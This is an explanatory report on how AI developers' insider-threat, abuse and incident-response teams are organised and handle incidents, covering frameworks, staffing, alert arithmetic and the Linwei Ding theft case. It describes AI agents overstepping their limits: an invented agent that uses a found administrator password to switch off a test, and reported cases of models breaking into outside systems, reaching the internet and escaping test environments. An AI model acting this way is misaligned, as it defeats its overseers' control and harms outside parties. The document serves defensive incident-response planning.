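# Insider threat and abuse response teams at AI developers, and how they handle incidents

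## What counts as a security event involving an AI model

Insider threat and abuse response teams deal with theft, misuse and break-ins at AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train large AI models and sell access to them. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to the company's systems, including employees, contractors and vendors' workers. The insider risk team, which some companies call the insider threat team, detects and investigates insiders who steal, leak, sabotage or misuse what they can access. The abuse team deals with customers who use the models harmfully, and it often includes threat intelligence investigators. A detection and response team of security engineers monitors logs and alerts, and leads the technical work when someone breaks in. Companies divide the work differently, but all these teams handle model-related security events.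 An event counts as one if it threatens a model, its weights, its safeguards or its secrets, if someone uses a model for an unauthorised action, or if a model carries out such an action itself.

### What a developer has to protect

The first kind of security event is the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, which are stored as files. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or logs, and the developer has no account to ban. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the product of billions of dollars of research and as priority targets for foreign intelligence services.

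Training methods are the code, data recipes and know-how used to produce the weights. They take up far less space than the weights, and an employee can take some of them by memory, without copying any files. Unreleased models need separate care because they may be more capable than any model on sale while their safeguards are still unfinished.

Safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and the model's own training to refuse certain requests. Information about these safeguards is also sensitive, because an attacker could use a list of what a classifier misses. Customer data means the questions people typed, the files they uploaded and the answers they got.

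Some security events involve access to a model rather than theft of its weights. A stolen staff login or customer key lets a thief use the model. Even a paying customer can take more than the company meant to sell. In a distillation attack, someone collects a model's answers on a large scale, without authorisation, to train a rival model, which then gains some of the original model's abilities.

### Four kinds of event

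Most cases fall under one of four headings. The examples are invented.

- An insider misuses access. *A contractor in his last week copies a folder of training code to a personal drive.*
- A customer abuses the model. *A fraud ring opens forty accounts and has the model write messages in the name of its victims' banks.*
- An outsider breaks in or finds a flaw. *A researcher changes one digit in a web address, sees a stranger's conversations, and writes to the company.*
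- The model itself acts beyond its authority. *An AI agent with orders to repair a failing test finds an administrator's password in a log and uses it to switch the test off.*

A vulnerability disclosure programme gives the researcher in the third example a published channel and rules for reporting security flaws. A bug bounty is a disclosure programme that pays for valid reports. Many programmes add a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules.

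The headings overlap. The same jailbreak (an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent) can be used by a fraudster and found by a researcher. An insider might sell a login to an outsider who then uses it for a distillation attack. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes just two categories: attacks on an AI system, and harm from its misuse or malfunction. It puts model theft in the first category, but puts distillation in the second when the aim is an uncensored copy. That is defensible, but it would be awkward for a company that wanted to use the category to decide who handles a case.

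Unlike the others, the fourth kind of event may have no attacker. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, which found that 95% were unintentional. The sample ends before chatbots and agents became mass products and includes only incidents that reached the public media, so it is a poor guide to what an abuse team sees in a week. It does suggest that looking for an attacker will sometimes be the wrong first step in a response.

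### When an event becomes an incident

NIST's Special Publication 800-61 is the standard reference for incident response in the United States. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced a version from 2012. It defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, even a single login, and an adverse event as one with a negative consequence. Its definition of "incident" comes from a 2014 federal statute and covers any occurrence that, without lawful authority, jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, as well as violations of law, security policies or acceptable use policies.

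The drafters probably wrote that last phrase with staff and their office computers in mind, but read literally it also covers a customer who breaks an AI developer's usage rules. A company with millions of users would then have thousands of incidents every day. A workable definition therefore needs to include a decision. Nelson and colleagues propose that an organisation set criteria in advance, and that someone declare an incident when an adverse event meets them. For these teams, an incident is an event that someone with authority has declared serious enough to need a coordinated response. The declaration usually comes with a severity level, which determines who is called, how fast, and who may make the hard decisions.

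### The ordinary cycle

The 2012 version of the guidance presented incident response as a loop of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues explain that this suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and usually over within a day or two. Because recovery now often takes weeks or months, they reorganised the material under six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. People apply lessons to all six functions as they learn them, instead of waiting until the end. Organisations may use whichever version suits them. The work itself has changed less than the diagram, as an ordinary case shows. Suppose someone tricks an engineer into typing her password on a fake login page.

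Long before an incident, the company prepares by deciding who may disconnect or shut down a system, keeping logs, testing its backups, and writing step-by-step instructions, called playbooks, for the more likely emergencies.

In the detection stage, monitoring software flags a login from an unusual place. Software has to do the first sorting because there are far too many suspicious events for people to read.

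To analyse an alert, a responder checks that it is real, estimates how serious it is, and works out what the intruder touched and in what order. Nelson and colleagues warn that if responders search only the machine they already know about, the intruder may carry on undisturbed on another.

Containment stops an incident from spreading, in this case by disabling the account and disconnecting the laptop. Responders sometimes prefer to watch the intruder for a while to gather evidence. Under the guidance, they can do this but should talk to the legal department first, since the intruder may use the delay to get further in. The next step is eradication, which means deleting malicious software and fixing the vulnerability.

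*Recover.* Engineers restore systems from clean backups, install patches and change passwords, then check that everything works.

*Learn.* Someone writes a report on what happened and how the response went, and the company changes its defences and its plan.

Recovery rests on the assumptions that the company still has a good copy of whatever was damaged and that it can make whatever was stolen useless, for example by changing a stolen password.

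### What the Coalition for Secure AI adds

The Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in 2025. The framework keeps the NIST cycle and adds AI-specific detail to each step. It sorts AI incidents into five domains: data, models, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction. These cover model theft, jailbreaks and "rogue agentic AI".

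Its most useful additions concern evidence. An ordinary server log records who connected and when. For an AI system the coalition also wants the full text of the prompt and of the answer, the version of the model, the documents it retrieved, and each call that an agent made to an outside tool. The reason is that a model will generally not give exactly the same output twice, even from the same input. An investigator who reruns the prompt may see something quite different from what the customer saw, so the original output has to be on file. (Keeping all of that text creates a privacy problem of its own, and the coalition asks for privacy controls on prompt logs.)

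The coalition lists containment measures that have no close counterpart in an office network. Engineers can roll back to an earlier version of the model, switch off an agent's tools, reset its memory, add emergency prompt filters or limit how many requests an account may send. They should take forensic copies first, because resetting an agent's memory destroys the record of what went into it. In a sample table of duties, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, the engineers carry it out, and the lawyers are consulted.

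The framework seems to fit a company that runs AI applications better than one that trains frontier models. Its six worked playbooks cover poisoned training data, malicious instructions hidden in prompts or documents, corrupted agent memory and stolen cloud credentials. None covers stolen model weights, although the coalition says model exfiltration deserves a playbook, and the framework has no separate category for insiders. Its example of rogue agentic AI is a system that closes a curtain when the user says thanks, which does not help a team respond to an agent that has used an administrator's password.

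### Why models fit the cycle badly

A conventional software flaw usually sits at an identifiable place in the code, and once engineers correct it, the same attack stops working. A jailbreak gets around a model's refusals, which are learned behaviour, so there is no single line to correct. Engineers can train the model against the trick or teach a classifier to spot it, but the attacker can then reword the request. If engineers make the defences too strict, the model starts refusing legitimate questions, such as a nurse asking about overdoses. The company can contain a jailbreak, often quickly, but it can rarely say that it has eradicated one, so the work is ongoing, like spam filtering.

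The usual recovery step does not work for stolen model weights. The company's own copy is undamaged, so there is nothing to restore, and no equivalent of a password reset will stop the thief's copy from running. The company can only warn people, go to court, look for signs that the copy is in use, and wait for newer models to make it less valuable. Other leaked secrets, such as medical records, cannot be taken back either, but stolen weights also give the thief a working model that can answer questions. Nearly all of the useful work has to happen before the copy is complete, so the response depends heavily on detection.

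With customers, the difficulty is detecting misuse. Someone who asks a model to search a program for security holes may intend to fix them or exploit them, and the request could be worded identically in both cases. The account is valid and nobody has broken into anything, so an investigator has to judge from patterns across many requests and accounts, and will miss some criminals and ban some people who were doing their jobs.

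When the model itself acts outside its permitted limits, responders can stop it and revoke its credentials, much as they would with an intruder. But the same model may also be running in many other places, including for paying customers, and the cause may lie in its training, in which case a rollback might not remove it.

Gekker and colleagues see similar gaps. They write that established practice already covers data leaks, but that there are no clear ways to detect or remedy model theft, tampering with models, adversarial inputs and misalignment incidents (a model pursuing something its developers did not intend). Several of them disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services and would gain from new demand. In May 2026 Raunak and Cihon, who work at NIST, left open the question of whether the existing guidance was sufficient, and laid out plans for one workstream on attacks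 against AI and another on misuse and malfunction. NIST (2026) had also received more than 1,400 comments on the preliminary draft of a separate Cyber AI Profile, and concluded from them that organisations want practical guidance that builds on their existing security practices. Meanwhile, developers have had to adapt the general cycle themselves.

### Responding, sharing and reporting

Handling an incident is also different from telling others about it, though people often confuse the two. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities. Incident response means containing, mitigating and recovering from an incident once someone has identified it. Information sharing is a continuing,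 mostly voluntary exchange of safety-relevant knowledge, in all directions, among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred, generally because a law or an agreement requires it.

Suppose an investigator finds a group using a new jailbreak to write malicious software. The company responds to the incident when it bans the accounts and adds a filter. It shares information when it sends the jailbreak to other developers so that they can test their own models against it. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Whether the company must also report the incident depends on the thresholds in the laws that apply to it.

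The distinction matters most for near-misses. The Forum wants companies to share these through voluntary channels, and argues that they will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. It represents the companies that would have that duty, so its preference for narrow triggers is unsurprising. It also argues, less comfortably for its members, that a duty to report does not give anyone the capacity to respond. Equally, a developer with that capacity can ban the accounts using a jailbreak within an hour and tell nobody, leaving the next developer to discover the same jailbreak from scratch.

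## Which team does what at the main developers

OpenAI and Anthropic both divide abuse and insider threat response among several teams. Banning a customer, disabling an employee's login and halting a model take different skills, and few people at an AI developer have the authority to do all three. Much of the public information about these teams comes from job advertisements, which are decent evidence of how a company divides responsibility because they describe what it intends someone to do. They don't show whether the company filled the post or whether the team does the work well.

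Google, Microsoft and Meta ran large security departments long before they sold AI models, so their insider threat and abuse response staff probably work in departments that also protect much besides AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have built their teams within a few years.

### OpenAI

OpenAI places its insider threat work in its Security department. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* describes an engineer who does general detection and response work with a strong emphasis on insiders. The engineer writes and tunes the rules that flag suspicious behaviour, and automates parts of the investigation. The threats include abuse of access, theft of intellectual property and new risks inside AI infrastructure. The engineer also supplies evidence and technical expertise to HR, lawyers and "peer investigative teams", which suggests other people run at least some of the investigations.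 The listed duties do not include interviewing colleagues.

Threat Intelligence is in the Security department too. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* describes the team's adversaries as both people who try to break into OpenAI and people who use its models to hack others. It makes sense to combine them because the same state-backed group may do both, and an investigator who has seen its servers in one case can recognise them in the other.

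Most other customer abuse goes to Intelligence and Investigations, which OpenAI lists separately from Security. According to OpenAI's job listing *Technical Abuse Investigator*, the team detects, investigates and disrupts misuse, particularly critical or novel harms. Candidates should know at least two fields from a list that includes fraud, terrorism, child exploitation, distillation and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read). Investigators take turns on call outside working hours and occasionally rotate into an incident response role, where they quickly assess a threat, act on it and brief senior leaders. OpenAI also wants investigators to build tools that let colleagues handle more cases, and judges their success partly by that. This seems the right measure, since customers far outnumber investigators.

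A criminal gang that uses ChatGPT to write malicious software would fall under both the Threat Intelligence team and the Intelligence and Investigations team. OpenAI expects its threat investigators to work closely with the safety, policy and integrity teams, so such cases presumably pass back and forth. It is not clear from the job advertisements which team would take a case first.

One post on OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)*, deals with the behaviour of the models themselves. It covers cases in which a model acts with increasing independence, persists when it should stop, or works around an obstacle in a way nobody intended. The investigator has to distinguish these from a model working normally on a long task. The team's mandate is misuse of OpenAI's products, and the post involves tracking such behaviour across the company's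 platform, so it seems to cover models that misbehave while a customer is using them. It is less clear whether it covers models that misbehave in internal tests, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has a dedicated Insider Risk Team to deter, identify, investigate and mitigate risks to the company's people, data and infrastructure. Its *Insider Risk Investigator* job posting describes a broader role than OpenAI's engineering post. The investigator sorts through alerts and analyses logs, but also interviews employees and runs cases from start to finish. Anthropic asks for three to five years' experience of investigative interviews, while OpenAI asks for knowledge of a scripting language and experience of leading incident response. A company needs both roles, because logs can show that someone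 copied a folder, but finding out why usually involves talking to the person.

Anthropic's investigators also monitor outside threats aimed at employees. A foreign intelligence service that wants an insider will often start by approaching a current employee. The mandate of OpenAI's Threat Intelligence team includes protecting staff from outside adversaries.

Detection and Response is a separate team at Anthropic. It works with the Insider Risk Team on investigations, alongside IT, HR and the lawyers.

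At Anthropic, customer abuse goes to a Threat Intelligence team, which does a different job from the OpenAI team of the same name. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that investigates real cases of misuse of Claude, the company's model, and works with "the broader Safeguards team", which is responsible for product safeguards. It gets leads from detection tools, Anthropic's enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Once it understands a case, it bans the accounts and passes what it has learned to the people who maintain the classifiers and usage policies. The description does not mention defending Anthropic's own network.

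It is harder to say who at Anthropic takes charge when a model exceeds its authority. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and "alerts a human". The post does not identify that person's team.

### Who leads, who helps and who must know

The table below assigns the four kinds of event from the previous section to teams. The assignments are an inference from the duties OpenAI and Anthropic describe and from ordinary security practice, and neither company has adopted them. Legal duties to notify people depend on the country and the facts, so the last column lists only the people who would need to know in most serious cases.

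| Event | Who leads | Who assists | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insider misuses access | Insider risk team | Detection and response, HR, legal, IT | Head of security, the company's top lawyer and very few others; police if it looks like a crime |
| A customer abuses the model | Abuse team; threat intelligence if the customer is a hacking group | Safeguards engineers, policy, legal | Head of product safety; police if someone is in danger; other developers if the method would work on their models |
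| An outsider breaks in or reports a flaw | Detection and response | Threat intelligence, the engineers who own the system, staff of the disclosure programme | Head of security, legal, customers whose data the intruder reached |
| A model acts beyond its authority | Detection and response, jointly with a named safety or alignment lead | The researchers running the model, the team that trained it, abuse investigators if a customer was using it | Heads of security and safety, senior leadership, the owner of any outside system the model reached |

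The last row has a joint lead, even though shared command is usually a bad idea in an emergency, because the response needs different kinds of expertise. In the first hours the work is mostly containment, which on-call security engineers can do at any time, but they are less likely to know whether the cause lies in the model's training. OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident that such behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident. Recognising it may take specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stages of training, which shape how a model behaves).

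Another option is to treat the model as an insider. Dempsey (2026), in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure*, advises companies to plan for "AI-specific insider threats", meaning agents that pursue a legitimate goal in ways nobody intended. The comparison is useful for detection because an agent, like an employee, holds valid credentials and works inside the network, and its actions may look harmless until someone compares them across many sessions. It is less useful after detection, since much of an insider team's skill lies in interviews, motives and employment law, none of which helps with a model. The insider risk team should probably share its detection methods and let another team lead the response.

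At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and a Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. Both belong to the governance process that reviewed the Hugging Face investigation and the repairs that followed. Neither is suited to running an urgent response, but someone has to decide in advance which events to report to them immediately.

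### One response team or several

OpenAI is now centralising its incident response, and events in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in seem to support the change. In late May 2026 an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet when they should not have been. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. The responders on call traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July responders found that the server hosting the message board had been compromised at administrator level. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

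The problem was partly that separate teams each held some of the information and did not pass it to the response function. But information also failed to move up within that function, since the responders on 27 June belonged to it and had already linked the scanning to the message board. A central team would not have helped unless somebody had also told the people on call which discoveries they had to escalate. OpenAI's revised plan does include triggers for escalation.

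Separate teams have advantages. Someone who investigates child exploitation needs different knowledge and psychological support from someone who reads network logs. A single team would also have to divide its attention between many daily cases of abuse by customers and rare but serious intrusions, and would probably neglect one or the other.

OpenAI's Preparedness team assesses whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team and given areas such as biology and cyber to senior staff in separate teams. OpenAI denied this and said it had made only one leadership change. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* connects the reported change to the company's plans to go public and to an instruction from its chief executive,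 Sam Altman, to cut back on side projects. If the report was accurate, OpenAI was spreading out its risk assessment in the same summer that it began to centralise its incident response. The two changes could be consistent, because an assessment can take weeks and benefits from being close to the specialists, whereas a response needs one person who can give an order within minutes.

The best way to handle incidents is probably to keep specialist investigators in separate teams but give them one place to send serious cases, one severity scale and one incident commander. OpenAI takes a modest step in that direction by rotating abuse investigators into an incident response role, where they learn whom to call.

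### How widely to share an insider case

Companies have good reason to limit insider investigations to people who need to know. The suspicion may be wrong, and an innocent employee's reputation would suffer if their name leaked. A leak could also prompt a guilty employee to delete files. The suspect may also be one of the responders or have friends among them.

According to Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office*, OpenAI's security staff found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room in late September 2026, two days after an employee had allegedly planted it. The company identified a suspect and referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI announced the discovery only after the arrest.

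But secrecy can lead responders to mishandle a case. A stolen password and a dishonest employee can produce much the same log entries at first. A responder who has not heard about an open insider case may lock the account, which warns the suspect, or may see that the employee has authorized access and close the alert. Evidence is also scattered. In the conference room case, prosecutors cited surveillance footage, the device itself and questions put to AI chatbots, including from an account belonging to the employee's spouse. At most companies, different teams would hold these records, and the abuse team would normally handle the chatbot account.

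A company can avoid some of this by sharing which account names and devices it is watching, but not why. At least one senior responder outside the insider risk team should be able to see the full list of open cases. Otherwise nobody will notice when two teams are investigating the same person.

### Where investigators report

OpenAI puts threat intelligence under security, so its investigators are close to the network logs and to the people who can revoke access. They can also connect an attack on the company with misuse of its models. Anthropic's investigators work with the people who build product safeguards, so they can quickly use what they learn from one banned account to improve a classifier. With this arrangement, though, a hacking group could appear in an abuse case and an intrusion at the same time without anyone comparing the two. A weekly meeting between the investigators and the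 security team might be enough to prevent this.

Both companies describe lawyers as partners of the insider team. Putting investigators under the legal department would have some advantages. Lawyers know employment and privacy law, they are further removed from the managers whose staff are under investigation, and in some countries work done at their direction is easier to keep out of court. But legal review takes time, and a department whose first duty is to protect the company may be reluctant to let investigators share findings with other developers. For insider cases, a sensible compromise is for investigators to work in security and get a lawyer's approval for intrusive steps, such as reading someone's private messages.

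Investigators will sometimes need to look into their own department, whichever one that is, so they should have a second route to senior leadership for those cases.

### Changes in staffing

By March 2024 OpenAI was advertising for someone who had already built an insider risk programme elsewhere to lead its own, and tied the post to a commitment it had made to the White House. In 2025 it dismissed some of the team, according to a report by The Information cited in Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. OpenAI confirmed the cuts and said it needed to adapt to a wider range of threats as it grew. The article gives no numbers, so it is unclear whether the company lost most of the team's capacity or replaced a few people with others who had different skills.

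SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and more thorough staff vetting. These measures reduce the number of people who could steal something, but investigators are still needed to handle thefts by those who still have access.

In 2026 both companies moved engineers into security on a much larger scale. A Reuters story that The Indian Express carried in November 2026 reports that OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers in August to improve its security infrastructure. The figure comes from one unnamed person. OpenAI has written that its new security standards took substantial engineering work and delayed frontier research, which is consistent with the story but doesn't confirm the figure. Thibault Sottiaux, the executive who moved the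 engineers, oversees product development and had recently taken charge of an initiative to secure internal systems. His product role puts him in a good position to free up engineers, but he also has products to ship, so it would be useful to know whether he or Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, decides when the engineers go back.

Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort earlier, in April 2026, that took precedence over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic disclosed the effort on 31 August, after its models had broken into outside systems during tests, but had not started it in response to those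 incidents.

These figures are not a fair basis for ranking the companies, because one is a share of an unknown total and the other is a rough count that also covers reliability and privacy. Neither company said it was hiring investigators. Anthropic's engineers cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and customer data, blocked outbound traffic from computing clusters by default, and made activity on its machines more visible. These changes should help an insider risk team, which now has fewer people to consider and better logs. By Anthropic's own account, the effort did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, and the break-ins it reported in July took place in a test environment run by one of those companies.

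## Finding and investigating insiders

An insider already has a login and a badge, so there may be no break-in to detect. The company instead has to notice when an authorized user misuses their access. This requires knowing which secrets matter, who may open them and what those people normally do with them. Most of this work happens long before anyone comes under suspicion, because logging can't be turned on retroactively.

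### Listing the secrets and cutting access

In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), John Carlin, a lawyer and former US Justice Department official, advised AI developers to start with an inexpensive step, an inventory of their proprietary data and who has access to it. Some smaller companies he had counselled had not thought about insider threats at all.

The inventory should include copies, which are harder to track than originals. A researcher may put a checkpoint (a copy of the weights from partway through training) on a test cluster for one experiment and forget about it. The list of who can reach the originals and copies is also longer than the staff directory. It includes contractors, administrators who can grant themselves access, and AI agents that run on an employee's credentials.

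The next step is to shorten the list of people who can access the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, is still the usual starting point. It describes 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff, extorting them and getting a spy hired. It recommends keeping every copy of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reducing the number of people authorised to access them, hardening the interfaces through which staff use a model, and running an insider threat programme. Most researchers need to run a model but don't need the file itself, so an interface that passes only questions and answers lets them work without being able to copy the weights. Later in 2024, RAND published a shorter playbook that keeps the report's five security levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker.

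These recommendations make leaks much easier to investigate because they reduce the number of suspects, for example from four thousand people to forty. But they only cover model weights, and insiders also take other things. Linwei Ding took chip and data centre designs from Google, and prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan of recording conversations at OpenAI.

Accounts differ on how widely OpenAI shares its secrets internally. In the November 2026 Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, five people familiar with the company's practices said it kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could read the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on Slack and GitHub. The five said staff had raised such concerns with senior leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT's release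 in 2022, and that some thought afterward that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights or all of the company's code. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive work, and one of the five confirmed this. Three of the people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as its test environments, and the company said it now does.

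The two accounts mostly fit together. The sources are largely describing past practice, and the company is describing the present without denying that the shared repository exists or that many people can read it. A count of how many employees can open each sensitive project would be better evidence than either side has offered. The company didn't address the sources' point that the repository was so large and confusing that it may have put off some thieves, and that an AI agent can now search it for them. Wide access also helps outsiders, because anyone who takes over an employee's account can read whatever that employee can. Researchers from a security firm reached the shared repository this way in July 2026.

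### Logs and alerts

Anthropic's job posting for an *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence* lists experience with three kinds of monitoring software. One is a security information and event management system, which gathers logs from laptops, servers and cloud accounts so that an investigator can search them together.

Data loss prevention software monitors data leaving the company. When someone emails a file, uploads it or copies it to a USB stick, the software compares it with a list of labels, patterns and known documents, then either blocks the transfer or records it. It works best on files that keep their original form. It works less well if the thief retypes a document or photographs the screen, and it doesn't help against a hidden microphone. Model weights should be easier to protect this way than documents because the files are so large that the volume of outgoing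 data is suspicious, although a patient thief can send them in small pieces.

Behaviour analytics software learns what each account usually does and flags departures from it, often by comparison with colleagues in the same job. For example, it could flag someone in billing who opens forty folders of training code one evening. A rule about forbidden files might miss this, because the company's permissions may allow that person to open them all. But the software also treats whatever a person was doing when it began to learn as usual, so someone who has taken a few files a week since joining may look normal.

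The questions employees ask internal AI tools are another useful source for AI developers, because they may reveal what someone was hoping to find, which file logs don't record. Logs of these questions are also unusually private, since people ask such tools about their health and their managers. A sensible policy would let software scan the logs for a few narrow patterns and require the same legal approval for reading them as for reading private messages.

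### Why most alerts are false

OpenAI wants its insider threat engineers to measure how well their detection rules perform, and simple arithmetic explains why.

In an invented example, a developer has 5,000 staff, and 5 of them are stealing secrets. An alert catches 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average, it flags 4.5 thieves (90% of 5) and about 50 innocent people (1% of 4,995), so about 8% of its flags are right (4.5 of roughly 54.5).

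An investigator who treated each flag as proof would be wrong eleven times out of twelve, even though the alert sounds accurate. Innocent people outnumber thieves a thousand to one, so even a small error rate produces more false flags than true ones. If there were only one thief, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct.

Suppose the company adds a second signal that flags 90% of thieves and 5% of everyone else, and opens a full investigation only when both signals flag the same person.

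| Rule | Thieves flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Both signals, independent | 4.05 | 2.5 | 62% |
| Both signals, but half of the innocent people flagged by the first also set off the second | 4.05 | 25 | 14% |

Used alone, the second signal is worse than the first, but adding it to the first removes 95% of the false cases. It also lowers the share of thieves the company catches from 90% to 81%.

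The improvement to 62% assumes that the signals are independent. Among innocent people, those who set off the first signal must be no more likely than anyone else to set off the second, and the same must hold among thieves. Real signals often aren't independent. For example, an engineer who is moving a project to a new server will copy thousands of files and work late for the same innocent reason. The last row of the table gives a rough idea of how much this reduces the improvement. The second signal should therefore come from a different part of the person's life at work, such as an undeclared outside job, rather than from another measure of how much they copied.

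The number of false cases also depends on how often a rule flags people. At a company with about 5,000 staff, a rule that wrongly flags 1% of them each year produces about 50 false cases a year. A rule that wrongly flags 1% every week produces about 2,600, and investigators will soon stop reading them.

An alert that is right only 8% of the time is still useful. At half an hour each, one analyst can review 54 flags in less than a week and find four thieves. But a single flag does not justify taking any action against an employee.

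### From an alert to an interview

Initial triage should rely on records, without involving colleagues. An analyst checks whether a work ticket explains the copying, whether a manager approved it, and whether a backup program did it automatically. The analyst also has to rule out a stolen password, which the detection and response team would handle. Some cases begin without an alert, when a colleague raises a concern or someone outside the company sends a tip, as has happened with contractors.

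If the investigator finds no innocent explanation, they open a case with a written reason and a defined scope. A lawyer advises on what the company may read, which depends on the country and on what the company has told staff about monitoring. HR knows whether the person has resigned, changed jobs or made a complaint. It also has to make sure the company treats employees consistently, especially when the person has criticised the company. Some of the safety researchers OpenAI has dismissed had done so.

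Before anyone speaks to the suspect, the investigator should preserve the logs and search them as far back as they go. Many systems delete logs after a few weeks, and there may have been earlier thefts that didn't trigger an alert. The investigator also keeps a record of who handled each piece of evidence, in case it ends up in court.

The interview comes late in the investigation because it warns the suspect. Two people normally conduct it, one asking questions and the other taking notes. They ask for the employee's own account before showing any documents, so that an innocent person has a fair chance to explain and a guilty one can't fit the story to the evidence. The employee may start deleting things right after the interview, so the company should decide beforehand which access it will cut and when.

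To revoke an employee's access, engineers have to disable the login, end open sessions, cancel access keys, deactivate the badge and collect the laptop. At an AI developer, they also have to stop any agents running under the employee's name, which could otherwise keep copying files.

If the evidence suggests a crime, the company can refer the case to the police, usually the FBI in the United States. Carlin told Axios that the FBI's regional offices will also brief AI developers on the insider threats they face, so a company that has been briefed knows whom to contact. A company that refers a case gives up some control over timing and publicity, but the police can obtain warrants to search homes, personal computers and private accounts, which the company has no right to search itself.

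### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware and software of its supercomputing data centres. He uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports that, according to trial evidence, he took more than 2,000 pages. The files described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer.

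The March 2024 indictment gives prosecutors' version of how Google missed this. Ding allegedly pasted text from Google's source files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google first noticed in early December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. On 8 December he told a company investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. According to the indictment, Google only then suspended his access, searched his earlier activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

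That is a delay of 19 months from the first upload, and the last three weeks are the most instructive. San Jose Inside reports that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which would be after the interview if these dates are right. Google already had a suspect, his explanation and his signed promise, but it had not yet checked his old logs.

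Ding had also hidden his absences. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used his badge to make it seem that he was in the office while he was in China promoting his company. Each record looked fine by itself, but comparing door records with the location of his network logins might have exposed this.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers had argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected the argument, but defence lawyers will probably try it again when a company shares its secrets widely.

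On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government during the period in question. The trade secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

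Logs proved what Ding took but not whom he meant to help. Investigators should therefore record evidence of copying separately from theories about motive, especially when a foreign government is the obvious suspect.

### Xuechen Li and xAI

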